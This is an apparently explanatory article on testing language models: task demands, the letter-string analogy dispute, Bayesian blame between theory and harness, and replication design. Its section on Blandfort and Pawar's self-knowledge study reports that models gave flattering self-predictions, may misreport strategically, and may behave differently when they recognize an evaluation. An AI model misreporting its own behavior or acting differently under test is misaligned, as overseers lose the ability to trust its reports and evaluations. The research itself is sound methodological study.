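| Reflective reasoning | Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Word prediction | Passages without their last word | Ask which word is likely to come next | Measure the word's probability right after the passage |
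| Grammar | Pairs of sentences, one of them ungrammatical | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The 13 models were all base models from five open families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral) and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hu and Frank also tested one of them, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training.

For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap between the formats in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is accuracy. The choice of scale can determine whether the gap shrinks or grows with model size. If a small model scores 90 percent in the easier format and 70 percent in the harder one, and a large model scores 99 and 95 percent, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 4 but rises from 1.35 to 1.65 in log odds.

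Even on this stricter scale, the gap shrank significantly with model size for analogies (p = 0.009) and grammar (p = 0.046). It also shrank for word prediction (p = 0.005), where it was measured as a difference in log probability. In OLMo 7B, the gap shrank with more training for analogies and word prediction, the two abilities tested for this effect. However, the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family, and on grammar neither Pythia nor OLMo did much better than chance when Hu and Frank asked the question directly.

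Reflective reasoning did not show a significant effect. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they strongly preferred other answers to both. A small model could therefore score passably in the low-demand format without any reflective reasoning.

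### Newer models and 101 languages

Hu and Frank tested models from early 2024 or earlier, none of which was trained as a chatbot. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, made the grammar comparison on newer models, using 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The two sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains".

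In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap between accuracy by probability comparison and accuracy on explicit questions fell from 47 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 to 7 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The smallest model therefore answered at most 53 percent of the explicit questions correctly, when guessing would give 50. The largest got 98.6 percent right by probability comparison and about 91.6 percent when asked, so it still made six times as many errors when asked.

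The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model in each family, averaged over all the languages.

| Model | Base: probabilities | Base: question | Chat-trained: probabilities | Chat-trained: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 80.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 68.7 |
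| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.5 | 81.9 | 82.4 | 80.5 |

A researcher who only asked the models the question would conclude that Llama 3.1 8B knows almost no grammar and Gemma 4 knows a lot, but their base versions score only five points apart by probability comparison. The gap between the two methods has nearly closed in the two newest families, and the chat-trained Gemma 4 scored six points higher when asked than by probability comparison.

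Chen and Jumelet conclude from the probability scores that chat training damages a model's grammar. Part of the drop may instead come from the test format, because they scored the chat-trained models on bare sentences inside the format for conversations, an unusual input for a chatbot. Hu and Frank counted a format as undemanding if it was close to what the model was trained to do. By that criterion, a question may be less demanding for a chatbot than a bare sentence.

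A small gap between the formats can also mean that both fail. In the 36 languages with little or no text on the web, the gap for the chat-trained Gemma 3 models was below 5 points at the smallest and largest sizes, because their probability comparisons were not far above chance either.

### Auxiliary oversight and its three sources

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure on a test of an ability always shows that the model lacks that ability. They describe three other possible causes of failure.

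Task demands are the most familiar. They accept Hu and Frank's grammar comparison as a clear case because the explicit question lowers performance, which makes it a demand, and because judging sentences is conceptually independent of tracking grammar, which makes the demand auxiliary.

Limits on computation at test time can hold a model back even if the task is free of extra demands. A model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass, just as a person may need pen and paper for a problem they cannot solve mentally. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can refine its internal state for more or fewer rounds before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it favored "jars", and after more rounds "glow sticks". The prompt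 did not change, so its wording cannot explain the early failure.

Interference between mechanisms is the hardest cause of failure to detect from a model's behavior alone. A small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can develop a general method for adding while answers it memorized earlier still lower its score on new sums. The score rises once further training removes the memorized answers.

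When a model fails an ability test, a researcher can change the format to test for a task demand, allow more reasoning to test for a computational limit, and examine the network's internals to test for interference.

### The analogy dispute

In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than undergraduates on most types of letter-string analogy. In one puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Critics suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in training. Hodel and West (*Response*, 2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024) therefore reordered the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt and asked for analogies based on it.

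On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell's human participants got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about as well with a shuffled alphabet, or one made of symbols, as with the ordinary one, while the models did worse. On the hardest puzzles everyone did badly, with people at 26 percent and GPT-4 at 20 percent. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked robust analogical reasoning. They had also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets, and GPT-4 correctly named the letter after a moved letter every time and the letter before it 97 percent of the time.

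Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed failures on shuffled-alphabet puzzles to a task demand. They argued that solving these puzzles requires converting letters into positions in the alphabet, which requires counting, and language models count badly. They gave 120 puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code got 21.7 percent right. Letting it reason step by step helped, but not enough to match people. The code-writing version scored 22.5 percent when told not to use code. GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters of the shuffled alphabet only 10.8 percent of the time.

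This last figure is compatible with GPT-4's near-perfect score on Lewis and Mitchell's check, because a model can name the next letter by finding a letter in the list and copying the one after it, whereas to find a distance it has to relate two places in the list. Half of Webb and colleagues' puzzles involved steps of two letters, where the distance matters. On one type of these puzzles, the version with code failed nine times out of ten. It measured the step with code only in its one success, and in the nine failures it assumed a step of one letter. Difficulty with counting therefore seems a good explanation for these failures, but a weaker one for failures on puzzles that need only the next letter.

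The GPT-4 runs with and without code also differed in other ways. In the preprint of the same paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) report that they ran plain GPT-4 at temperature 0 and told it to give only the answer. The version with code ran at temperature 1, could explain its answers at length, and got another attempt whenever it declined to answer. The later test in which the same version could not use code is the best evidence that these differences did not produce the gain.

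Lewis and Mitchell reply that the puzzles do not require counting. To see what comes after "b" in a shuffled alphabet, a solver needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the new order, not know that "b" is the sixth letter. The shuffled alphabets were designed to test that understanding. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell, who developed the puzzles, meant to exclude arithmetic with letter positions. If Lewis and Mitchell are right, the supposed demand is part of the ability. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) similarly attributes the models' difficulty to retrieval, abstraction and re-representation, which are stages of analogical reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to track how many steps to take, but can easily look back at the printed alphabet.

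Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues tested whether a missing sub-skill explains the failures in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024). They gave analogy problems with short letter strings to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models, using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the adults, the children and three of the models.

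| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |

In a separate test, the models had to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. They did worse at two places than at one, which could explain their trouble with analogies that skip a letter. But they often failed analogies based on the previous letter, even though they had little trouble naming it. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on the naming test in all three alphabets, yet its performance on the analogies got worse across them. Difficulty finding nearby letters or symbols therefore explains only part of the failure.

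When Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule alone, all four models could apply a repetition rule, such as doubling the last character, to unfamiliar symbols. Such a rule does not depend on the order of the list, so the result fits both sides' accounts. Webb and colleagues blame the counting of places, while Lewis and Mitchell blame a weak grasp of order. The study also limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning, so it did not rule out a computational limit.

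Counting cannot explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. When they moved the empty cell in the digit grids from the bottom right corner to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 percent, while GPT-4's fell from 81 to 48 percent. GPT-4 could identify the empty cell's position in nine cases out of nine. A different demand may be responsible, because a model can fill an empty cell at the end of a grid by continuing the text, but cannot do this for a cell in the middle. That explanation needs a separate test, because success with code on letter strings does not test it.

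### The dispute in 2026

The disagreement is unresolved. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites the drop on shuffled alphabets as evidence against language models, and *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) considers it unclear whether models' analogies come from abstraction or from sophisticated pattern-matching. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) identified a sequence of three computations inside the models that carries out abstract reasoning. This evidence of competence does not depend on how a model formats its answer, but it does not show that the same mechanism works for a shuffled alphabet.

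The dispute is based on models from 2022 to 2024, most of which had to answer immediately. Lewis and Mitchell left testing models trained to reason for later work. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites findings that explicit reasoning, rather than size or fine-tuning, reliably makes models count letters correctly. If counting was the obstacle, current models that reason before answering should solve the shuffled alphabets without code. If they can solve them only with code, counting is a poor explanation.

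### Matching the instructions

Comparisons between people and models can also go wrong because the two groups take different tests. Millière and Rathkopf describe a disagreement about nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets carries are heavy", in which "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models. Lampinen objected in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

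The result removes the evidence that people are better, since that evidence came from an unequal comparison. It does not fully settle what the models could do before they saw examples, because examples can teach a pattern as well as explain a task. The same is true of the training people received. A researcher could separate the two effects by using examples that show the task's format but contain no nested clauses.

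Chen and Jumelet's results suggest that nesting is not the main source of the remaining agreement errors in English. After chat training, Gemma 4 got 43 English pairs wrong that its base version had got right. Of those pairs, 37 had no misleading noun between subject and verb. However, the sentence pairs were not designed to test deep nesting.

### Excuses and extra help

One objection is that task demands can be used to excuse any failure. Every test requires something besides the ability being tested, even if only reading the question, so a model's defender can always name a demand afterwards. Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions limit this. The demand must lower performance, which an experiment can show, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability, which requires an argument about the construct.

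To meet the first condition, a researcher can remove the demand and check which scores rise. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of analogies right in the ordinary alphabet and 20 percent in a shuffled one. If printing each letter's position next to it raises the scores to 82 and 75 percent, the aid has removed a difficulty specific to shuffled alphabets. If the model instead starts at 40 and 20 percent and the aid raises both scores by 30 points, it probably helps with analogies in general. Hu and Frank's prediction about size could also have failed, and for reflective reasoning the evidence did not support it.

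The second condition is harder to satisfy because the experiment's results cannot settle it. Webb and colleagues and Lewis and Mitchell can agree on every score and still disagree about whether working with a new alphabet is part of analogical reasoning. The phrase "under ideal conditions" in the definition of competence is open to similar dispute. With enough time and tools, a system might solve a puzzle by trying every possible answer, and few people would call that reasoning by analogy.

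The opposite objection is that a format with fewer demands may do part of the task for the model. Webb and colleagues write that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions. In the sample response they print, GPT-4 worked out the rule in words, but its code also applied the rule and assembled the answer. Printing the positions in the prompt would remove the need to count but leave GPT-4 to do those later steps itself.

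Answer options can help in the same way. Someone who cannot work out the price of the coat can still check the options against the two facts in the problem and see that $1.50 fits and $3 does not. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, a choice between a right and a wrong response to each of 69 puzzles that it had never solved. It picked the right one 95.65 percent of the time. The study concludes that models can have the necessary knowledge and still fail to generate an answer. But the right responses came from another model, OpenAI's o1, so R1 may have chosen partly by how the responses were written. And if the ability in question is finding a solution, R1 did not have to use it, because the solution was already among the options.

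Forced choice is not always easier, though. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing among them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be hard to reject. Whether a format removes a demand or supplies part of the answer therefore depends on the options and on the ability the researcher claims to measure. Having to write a solution is an added demand if the claim is that a model can recognize a correct one, but it is part of the ability being tested if the claim is that the model can solve the problem.

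## How to divide the blame between the construct and the test

Researchers can use task demands, option order or extraction rules to explain a failed prediction without giving up the construct. Deduction cannot show which explanation is right, but a researcher who can assign a probability to each one can calculate how much the failure should lower confidence in the construct. The philosopher John Dorling proposed such a calculation in 1979, based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

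### One failure at two levels of trust

Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to the theory that a model answering as a person has a level of extraversion that its answers reflect. The researcher also assigns a probability of 0.9 to the harness being sound, meaning that all the auxiliary assumptions hold, and treats the two as independent. The prediction is again that the outgoing persona will score higher than the shy one. The chance that this prediction fails depends on whether the theory is true and whether the harness is sound, which gives four cases.

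| Theory | Harness | Probability beforehand | Chance that the prediction fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| True | Faulty | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 |
| False | Sound | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.3150 |
| False | Faulty | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 |

The products in the two rows where the theory is true add up to 0.0475, and those in all four rows add up to 0.3875. The failed prediction therefore lowers the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.0475/0.3875, or about 0.12.

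If a researcher is only 40 percent sure of the harness, the products are 0.01, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.15, and the probability of the theory falls only to 0.16/0.45, or about 0.36. That much doubt is realistic, since eight independent assumptions that are each 90 percent likely to be true have only a 43 percent chance of all being true.

The failure also lowers trust in the harness, from 0.9 to 0.87 in the first case and from 0.4 to 0.33 in the second. How the loss divides depends on the two starting probabilities. Dorling's example was a wrong prediction about the moon's motion. Newton's theory started at 0.9, and the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter started at 0.6. The failure left Newton's theory at almost 0.9 and lowered the assumption to below 0.01. In the persona test, if the theory and trust in the harness both start at 0.9, the theory falls to 0.56 and trust in the harness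 falls to 0.67.

### Where the numbers come from

The 0.05 is the easiest figure to justify, because in the earlier example with flat answer distributions, 30 runs per persona failed to put the averages in the right order about 4 percent of the time.

The 0.5 for a faulty harness is much less certain because it lumps together different faults. A template that makes every persona give the same answers nearly always produces a failure, but one that rewards repeating the persona's words rarely does. If a faulty harness produces a failure 95 percent of the time, the theory's probability in the 40 percent case ends at 0.41 instead of 0.36. If it does so only 10 percent of the time, the probability ends at 0.19, because the failure is evidence that the harness was sound. Researchers can estimate these rates by planting known faults in their harness and counting the failures.

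Philosophers disagree about how much the calculation achieves. Michael Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard version begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution. Such a sceptic has no reason to grant the figures in the fourth column. Strevens's alternative needs fewer figures. It considers only what follows from learning that the theory T and the auxiliary assumptions A are not both true. If T and A are independent,

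P(T afterwards) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

For the persona test this gives 0.09 when P(A) is 0.9 and 0.38 when it is 0.4, close to the earlier results.

Fitelson and Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. A failed prediction usually gives us more information than the fact that something was false. If both personas score exactly 3.00, for instance, the most likely explanation is that the model always picks the middle option, but Strevens's formula leaves that information out. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two accounts and favors Dorling's.

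In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo argues that restating the problem in Bayesian terms does not solve it. Mayo holds that scientists often find out which hypothesis to blame by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that auxiliary hypotheses can have their own test records, which can guide the choice of which to blame without Bayesian probabilities.

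The calculation is still useful to a researcher who accepts this criticism. It shows how strongly the verdict depends on trust in the harness, which separate tests can raise or lower.

### When a theory has earned a defence

The philosopher Imre Lakatos divided a scientific theory into a hard core, which its supporters protect, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they may change. Changing these assumptions after a failure is not always an excuse, because an added assumption can lead to a discovery, as it did with Neptune (Gershman, 2019).

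Lakatos calls a repair progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of them succeed, and the repair grows out of the theory's own ideas. A research programme is degenerating if it needs more and more repairs that don't meet these conditions. Postulating the planets Neptune and Vulcan led to new predictions in both cases, but astronomers found only Neptune.

If the shy persona outscores the outgoing one, a defender may say that shyness made the model polite, so it agreed with everything. This explanation is testable if it has other implications. A polite respondent should also agree with unrelated items, including contradictory pairs such as "I like the city best" and "I like the country best". If the shy persona rejects one item in each pair, the explanation fails.

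In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl warned against repairs that apply only to the failure they are meant to explain. A researcher who blames politeness for one failed test has to explain why it did not spoil the tests that succeeded.

Meehl also thought that a theory deserves this effort only if it has a good track record, or "money in the bank", and its research programme is not degenerating. A theory builds a track record by making correct predictions that would be a very strange coincidence if the theory were false. In Meehl's example, a theory of the weather gains nothing by predicting that it will rain in April, something by naming the five days on which it will rain, and a great deal by giving the amount of rain on each.

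Near misses also support a theory if its prediction was precise. Meehl proposed judging an error against the range of values possible beforehand. If the predicted gap between the personas is 2.0 to 2.5 and the measured gap is 1.8, the error is 0.2 on a range of 8 points, or 2.5 percent. A theory that predicted only that one persona would score higher would have been right, but the result would support it less.

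Few constructs that researchers apply to language models have a record of successful predictions. Most of the predictions are only directional, such as a higher score for an outgoing persona, and more demanding ones have often failed. Scores on the Big Five questionnaire predicted none of the measured behaviors of 11 models across separate sessions, and response bias explained most of the differences between 56 models' scores.

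A language model may reproduce human test results, such as the familiar correlations between personality traits, without having the traits, because its training text contains questionnaires, their norms and many descriptions of outgoing people. Even a successful precise prediction therefore supports a theory about a language model less than it would support a theory about people.

Some claims about test procedures have better support. Hu and Frank predicted that task demands would hurt weaker models more. The prediction could have failed, but it held for three of four abilities. A researcher who blames task demands when a model fails to show an ability therefore has more evidence than one who blames a template when a model fails to show a trait.

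### Checking the blamed assumption separately

A researcher who blames an auxiliary assumption for a failed test needs evidence other than the failure itself. If a persona test fails and the researcher rewrites the template until the test succeeds, the success proves little. Suppose the theory is false and each new template has a 30 percent chance of producing the predicted result anyway. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent.

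Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows how far this freedom can go. Surprisal theory holds that a word is harder to read the less expected it is, measured by the negative logarithm of its probability under some language model. The theory does not say which model. For any difficulties d(u) of the possible next words u, a researcher can construct a model that fits:

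q(u) = exp(−d(u)) / [the sum of exp(−d(w)) over all possible words w]

Suppose three possible words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. The formula gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each surprisal is the word's difficulty minus the same constant, which the theory allows. The fit is perfect, as it would be for any three difficulties.

Cotterell concludes that researchers have to justify their choice of language model without using the reading data that the theory is supposed to explain. For two decades they mostly assumed that the right model was the one that best predicted ordinary text. Recent evidence suggests that this assumption is wrong, since beyond a certain model size, better text prediction goes with worse prediction of reading times. Cotterell suggests deriving the model from independent facts about readers, such as the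 limits of their memory. Choosing a prompt template because it gives the expected personality scores is the same mistake, on a smaller scale, as choosing a language model because it fits the reading data.

Many parts of a test harness are easy to check independently. A researcher can run the scoring code on answers whose correct score is known, and test for position bias with questions unrelated to personality.

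The Bayesian example shows how much such a check matters. Suppose a sound harness passes a set of checks 95 percent of the time and a faulty one passes 7 percent of the time. If the harness passes, the probability that it is sound rises from 0.4 to 0.38/0.422, or 0.9. The same failed prediction then lowers the theory's probability to 0.12 instead of 0.36, even if the researcher ran the checks after the failure. If the harness fails the checks, the probability that it is sound falls to about 0.03. The theory's probability is then 0.49 after the failed prediction, which is almost no evidence against the theory.

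### Models' predictions of their own behavior

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) investigated unusually thoroughly why a prediction failed. The construct was self-knowledge. If a model knows how it tends to behave, its self-description should predict its measured behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations of behavior, such as discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They ran these on six small to mid-size models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three both with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in all. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answered multiple-choice questions in various academic subjects, and a user then insisted on another answer. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. They also described the situation to the model, asked how often it would give in, and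 correlated the predicted and measured rates across subjects.

Across all models and evaluations, the average correlation was +0.04. Some models gave the same prediction for every condition, which counted as a correlation of zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject.

Blandfort and Pawar treat the experiment as two chains that both start from the model's disposition. One leads through the question to a prediction, and the other through the model's behavior to a measured rate. They list eight places where information can get lost, L0 to L7, and match their controls to these places.

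| Place | What could go wrong | Main controls | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: shared assumptions | No single disposition lies behind answers and behavior, or asking changes it | Separate records for each model and reasoning setting; new measurements after fine-tuning | Mostly assumed |
| L1: the question | It leaves out what the evaluation measures | A description of the procedure; the exact test items | Long interactions with tools |
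| L2: the model's reading of it | The model has other situations in mind | Split-half reliability; the exact items | Long interactions with tools |
| L3: access to self-knowledge | The model has nothing specific to itself to report | Generic-subject questions; comparison with other models | This is the construct itself |
| L4: the answer | The model denies or flatters | Deniable questions; slang; forced choices | Deliberate misreporting |
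| L5: the researcher's use of the answer | Tuning on the test data | Settings fixed before a single final test | Nothing major on single-turn evaluations |
| L6: the behavior | The model recognizes the test or remembers it | An argument that familiarity should make prediction easier | Recognition of tests |
| L7: the measured rate | Too few samples | Noise ceilings | Nothing major about sampling noise |

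Split-half reliability, the agreement between two halves of the repeated answers, was 0.8 to 0.95, so the models gave nearly the same self-descriptions each time. Blandfort and Pawar also estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the sampling noise in the measured rates, and dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. Even at the lowest of these figures, noise would only reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.5 × √0.8 × 0.71, or 0.32, so it cannot explain the +0.04. But a model that misunderstood the question the same way each time would also have high reliability.

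The model is unlikely to misunderstand the question once it sees the exact test items. Putting the items in the prompt raised the correlation to +0.24, while describing the measurement procedure without them did not help. The original question was therefore part of the problem, and a researcher who stopped here might conclude that a better test had found some self-knowledge.

Results from questions about a generic subject count against that conclusion. Blandfort and Pawar gave the same models the same items but asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the models themselves, and the answers predicted each model's behavior slightly better, at +0.28. The original questions also used the word "you" to describe the situation, so a model might have imagined itself even when asked about AI agents in general. In a separate test on the six smaller models, they removed every "you" from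 the text around the items. The self question then reached +0.37 and the generic question +0.38.

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at +0.35. Comparing this with the model's own answers is not quite fair, because averaging cancels some of the errors in individual models' answers. When one model's answers were instead paired with one model's behavior, they matched its own behavior at +0.27 and other models' behavior at +0.25.

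These controls show more than repeating the test would. The same items and answer format gave usable information when the question was about AI agents in general, so the harness was not simply broken, but it failed to pick up information specific to the model.

There also had to be something specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of behavior that is peculiar to one model as

1 − (r_pool / c)²

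where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. For example, if r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56 percent. The estimate was about 4 percent for knowledge questions, where most models struggle with the same subjects, and about 97 percent for one evaluation of rule-breaking by an airline booking agent. A failure on the knowledge questions therefore says little about self-knowledge.

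The models may have known their tendencies but refused to admit them. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they did give rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which the respondent says only how many behaviors on a list apply, but the correlation was 0.00 on the four evaluations they tested. A question in slang, with a remark that models do this all the time, produced a correlation of about +0.47 in Llama 4 Maverick but did not work for the other models. Blandfort and Pawar accept that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

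On the four evaluations that involve long tasks, the model saw only the starting situation, so its poor predictions there may come from the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction. No control tested whether models behave differently when they recognize an evaluation. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, mostly with the newest models, the model never misbehaved. Either a safe disposition or recognition of the test could explain that.

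For single-turn behavior, then, most of the blame falls on the claim that a model's self-description draws on knowledge specific to that model. The claim keeps a little support, because with the exact items in the prompt, models' answers added a correlation of +0.12 beyond what other models' behavior predicted, mainly in two evaluations.

The failure also does not extend to every kind of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next reply to a given prompt, and its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but its self-reports about general tendencies barely moved, from +0.18 to +0.19. The construct has to be defined narrowly enough for a researcher to say which kind of self-knowledge failed.

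A personality questionnaire for the default assistant also asks a model to describe its general tendencies, so the generic-subject control applies. A researcher can ask the model how talkative AI assistants are in general and compare that answer with the one it gives about itself.

### Excluding rival explanations one by one

Clinical neuropsychologists face a similar problem, because a low score on a memory test may come from memory loss, poor concentration, refusal to engage or deliberate underperformance. They routinely check for these causes using evidence other than the score. One check is a recognition test with two options per question. Someone guessing on 50 such questions gets about 25 right on average and has about a 0.3 percent chance of getting 15 or fewer, so a person who scores that low probably knew the answers and avoided them.

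Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, adapt this practice to machines. Their alternatives criterion requires a researcher to list explanations for a result that don't involve a process shared with people, and to rule out each one that applies with its own test. To test for a bias in how the model uses the answer scale, the researcher balances the answer options and counts refusals in each condition. To test for a biased judge model, the researcher compares its ratings with those of human raters. To test for answers memorized from published questionnaires, the researcher uses new or paraphrased items.

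They consider extrapolation from training text the most critical alternative explanation, and propose testing it with forecasts. At least two models from other developers are given the same input as the model under study and predict the score a person would get and the score a model would get. If the forecasts match the result, the experiment cannot distinguish a real state from a continuation of familiar text.

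Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a 2025 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after stories about traumatic events and fell after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. But in new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any of the forecasts. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence of anxiety.

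Their audit of 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines, or induce comparable states in them, found that no study of a text-trained model had used a test to rule out extrapolation. Two language models coded the studies and classified 41 of them the same way.

The criterion is strict. A model that shared a process with people would also give the answers the forecasts predict, so a match does not show that the process is missing, as Schulz and Scheuber accept.

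Almost any reader would predict that the outgoing persona scores higher than the shy one, and a model with no trait of its own could produce that result by extrapolating from text about outgoing people. The 70 percent chance of failure under a false theory and a sound harness is therefore far too high. If that chance is 10 percent instead, a failure lowers belief in the theory only from 0.5 to 0.40, but lowers trust in the harness from 0.9 to 0.57. Failing such an easy prediction mostly suggests a broken harness. To test the theory, the researcher needs a prediction that a model would be unlikely to satisfy by extrapolating from text.

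### Replications that change one assumption at a time

A single check examines only one possible cause of a failed result. Systematic replication examines several through a linked series of studies planned in advance. Close replications repeat the original procedure to see whether the failure recurs. Conceptual replications change particular auxiliary assumptions to see whether the result depends on them.

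For the persona test, a researcher could combine three wordings, two option orders and two extraction rules, and run both personas in all 12 versions. If the gap is about 2.1 in the six versions scored from free text and about 0.3 in the six scored from first-token probabilities, the extraction rule is the most likely cause of the failure. If the gap is 0.3 in all 12, none of the three varied parts explains the failure. The versions still share the persona sentences, the inventory and the model, so later studies in the series have to replace those too.

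Multiverse analysis is a related method, in which researchers run every defensible combination of their choices and report all the results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reanalyzed a study that linked a country's trade with China to its news coverage of China. They found 144 plausible combinations of six decisions. All the estimates were positive, as in the original study, although some uncertainty intervals included zero.

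Linde and colleagues also recommend reporting the combinations that fail to produce a result. For a questionnaire, those would include templates to which a model gives no valid answers. They warn that the choice of combinations can itself bias the result, and advise researchers to preregister it.

A multiverse shows how often a conclusion holds across reasonable choices, but a planned series of replications is better for assigning blame because each study changes a specific assumption for a stated reason.

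### An order of checks for the outgoing and shy personas

Meehl thought nobody had given clear rules for which auxiliary assumption to question first. For software, it is sensible to start with the checks that take little effort and do not involve the trait. This order would apply if, for example, the predicted gap between the personas were 2.0 to 2.5 points and the measured gap were 1.2.

1. **Write down the claim before the first run.** The claim here concerns prompted personas, not the trained model. The researcher records the predicted range, the planned versions of the harness, and how far to trust each assumption.

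2. **Read the prompts and the raw outputs.** Both persona sentences have to be in the prompts as sent, and the recorded answers have to match what the model wrote. This catches an empty persona slot or a "3 out of 5" that the code read as a 5.

3. **Run the scoring code on known answers.** The earlier set of eight extraversion answers has to produce 4.38 and not 3.38, the result without the flips.

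4. **Test the persona without the inventory.** The model writes a reply to a party invitation as each persona, and people who do not know the personas sort the replies. If they cannot tell them apart, the persona sentences probably failed as a treatment, and the inventory has not tested the theory.

5. **Test the answer scale on unrelated statements.** The model rates "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" with the options in both orders. An unbiased model should answer 5 and 1. Suppose it averages 3.8 and 1.4 with the options in ascending order, and 4.6 and 2.2 in descending order. The gap is 2.4 instead of 4.0 in both, so the scale shrinks differences to 60 percent of their size.

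6. **Run all the planned versions.** Each persona gets the same wordings, orders and extraction rules, with enough runs to estimate the answer distributions. The pattern of stable and unstable scores then shows which conclusions about the trait are still possible.

7. **Turn the suspected fault into a new prediction.** If the scale shrinks every gap to 60 percent, the measured 1.2 corresponds to a true gap of 2.0, just inside the predicted range. That fits, but the researcher already knew the 1.2. The repair also implies that the same harness will show a gap of 1.2 to 1.5 on a different extraversion inventory, which the researcher has not yet run. This step assumes that the pull is equally strong for facts and for self-descriptions. It may be weaker for facts, because the model is surer of them.

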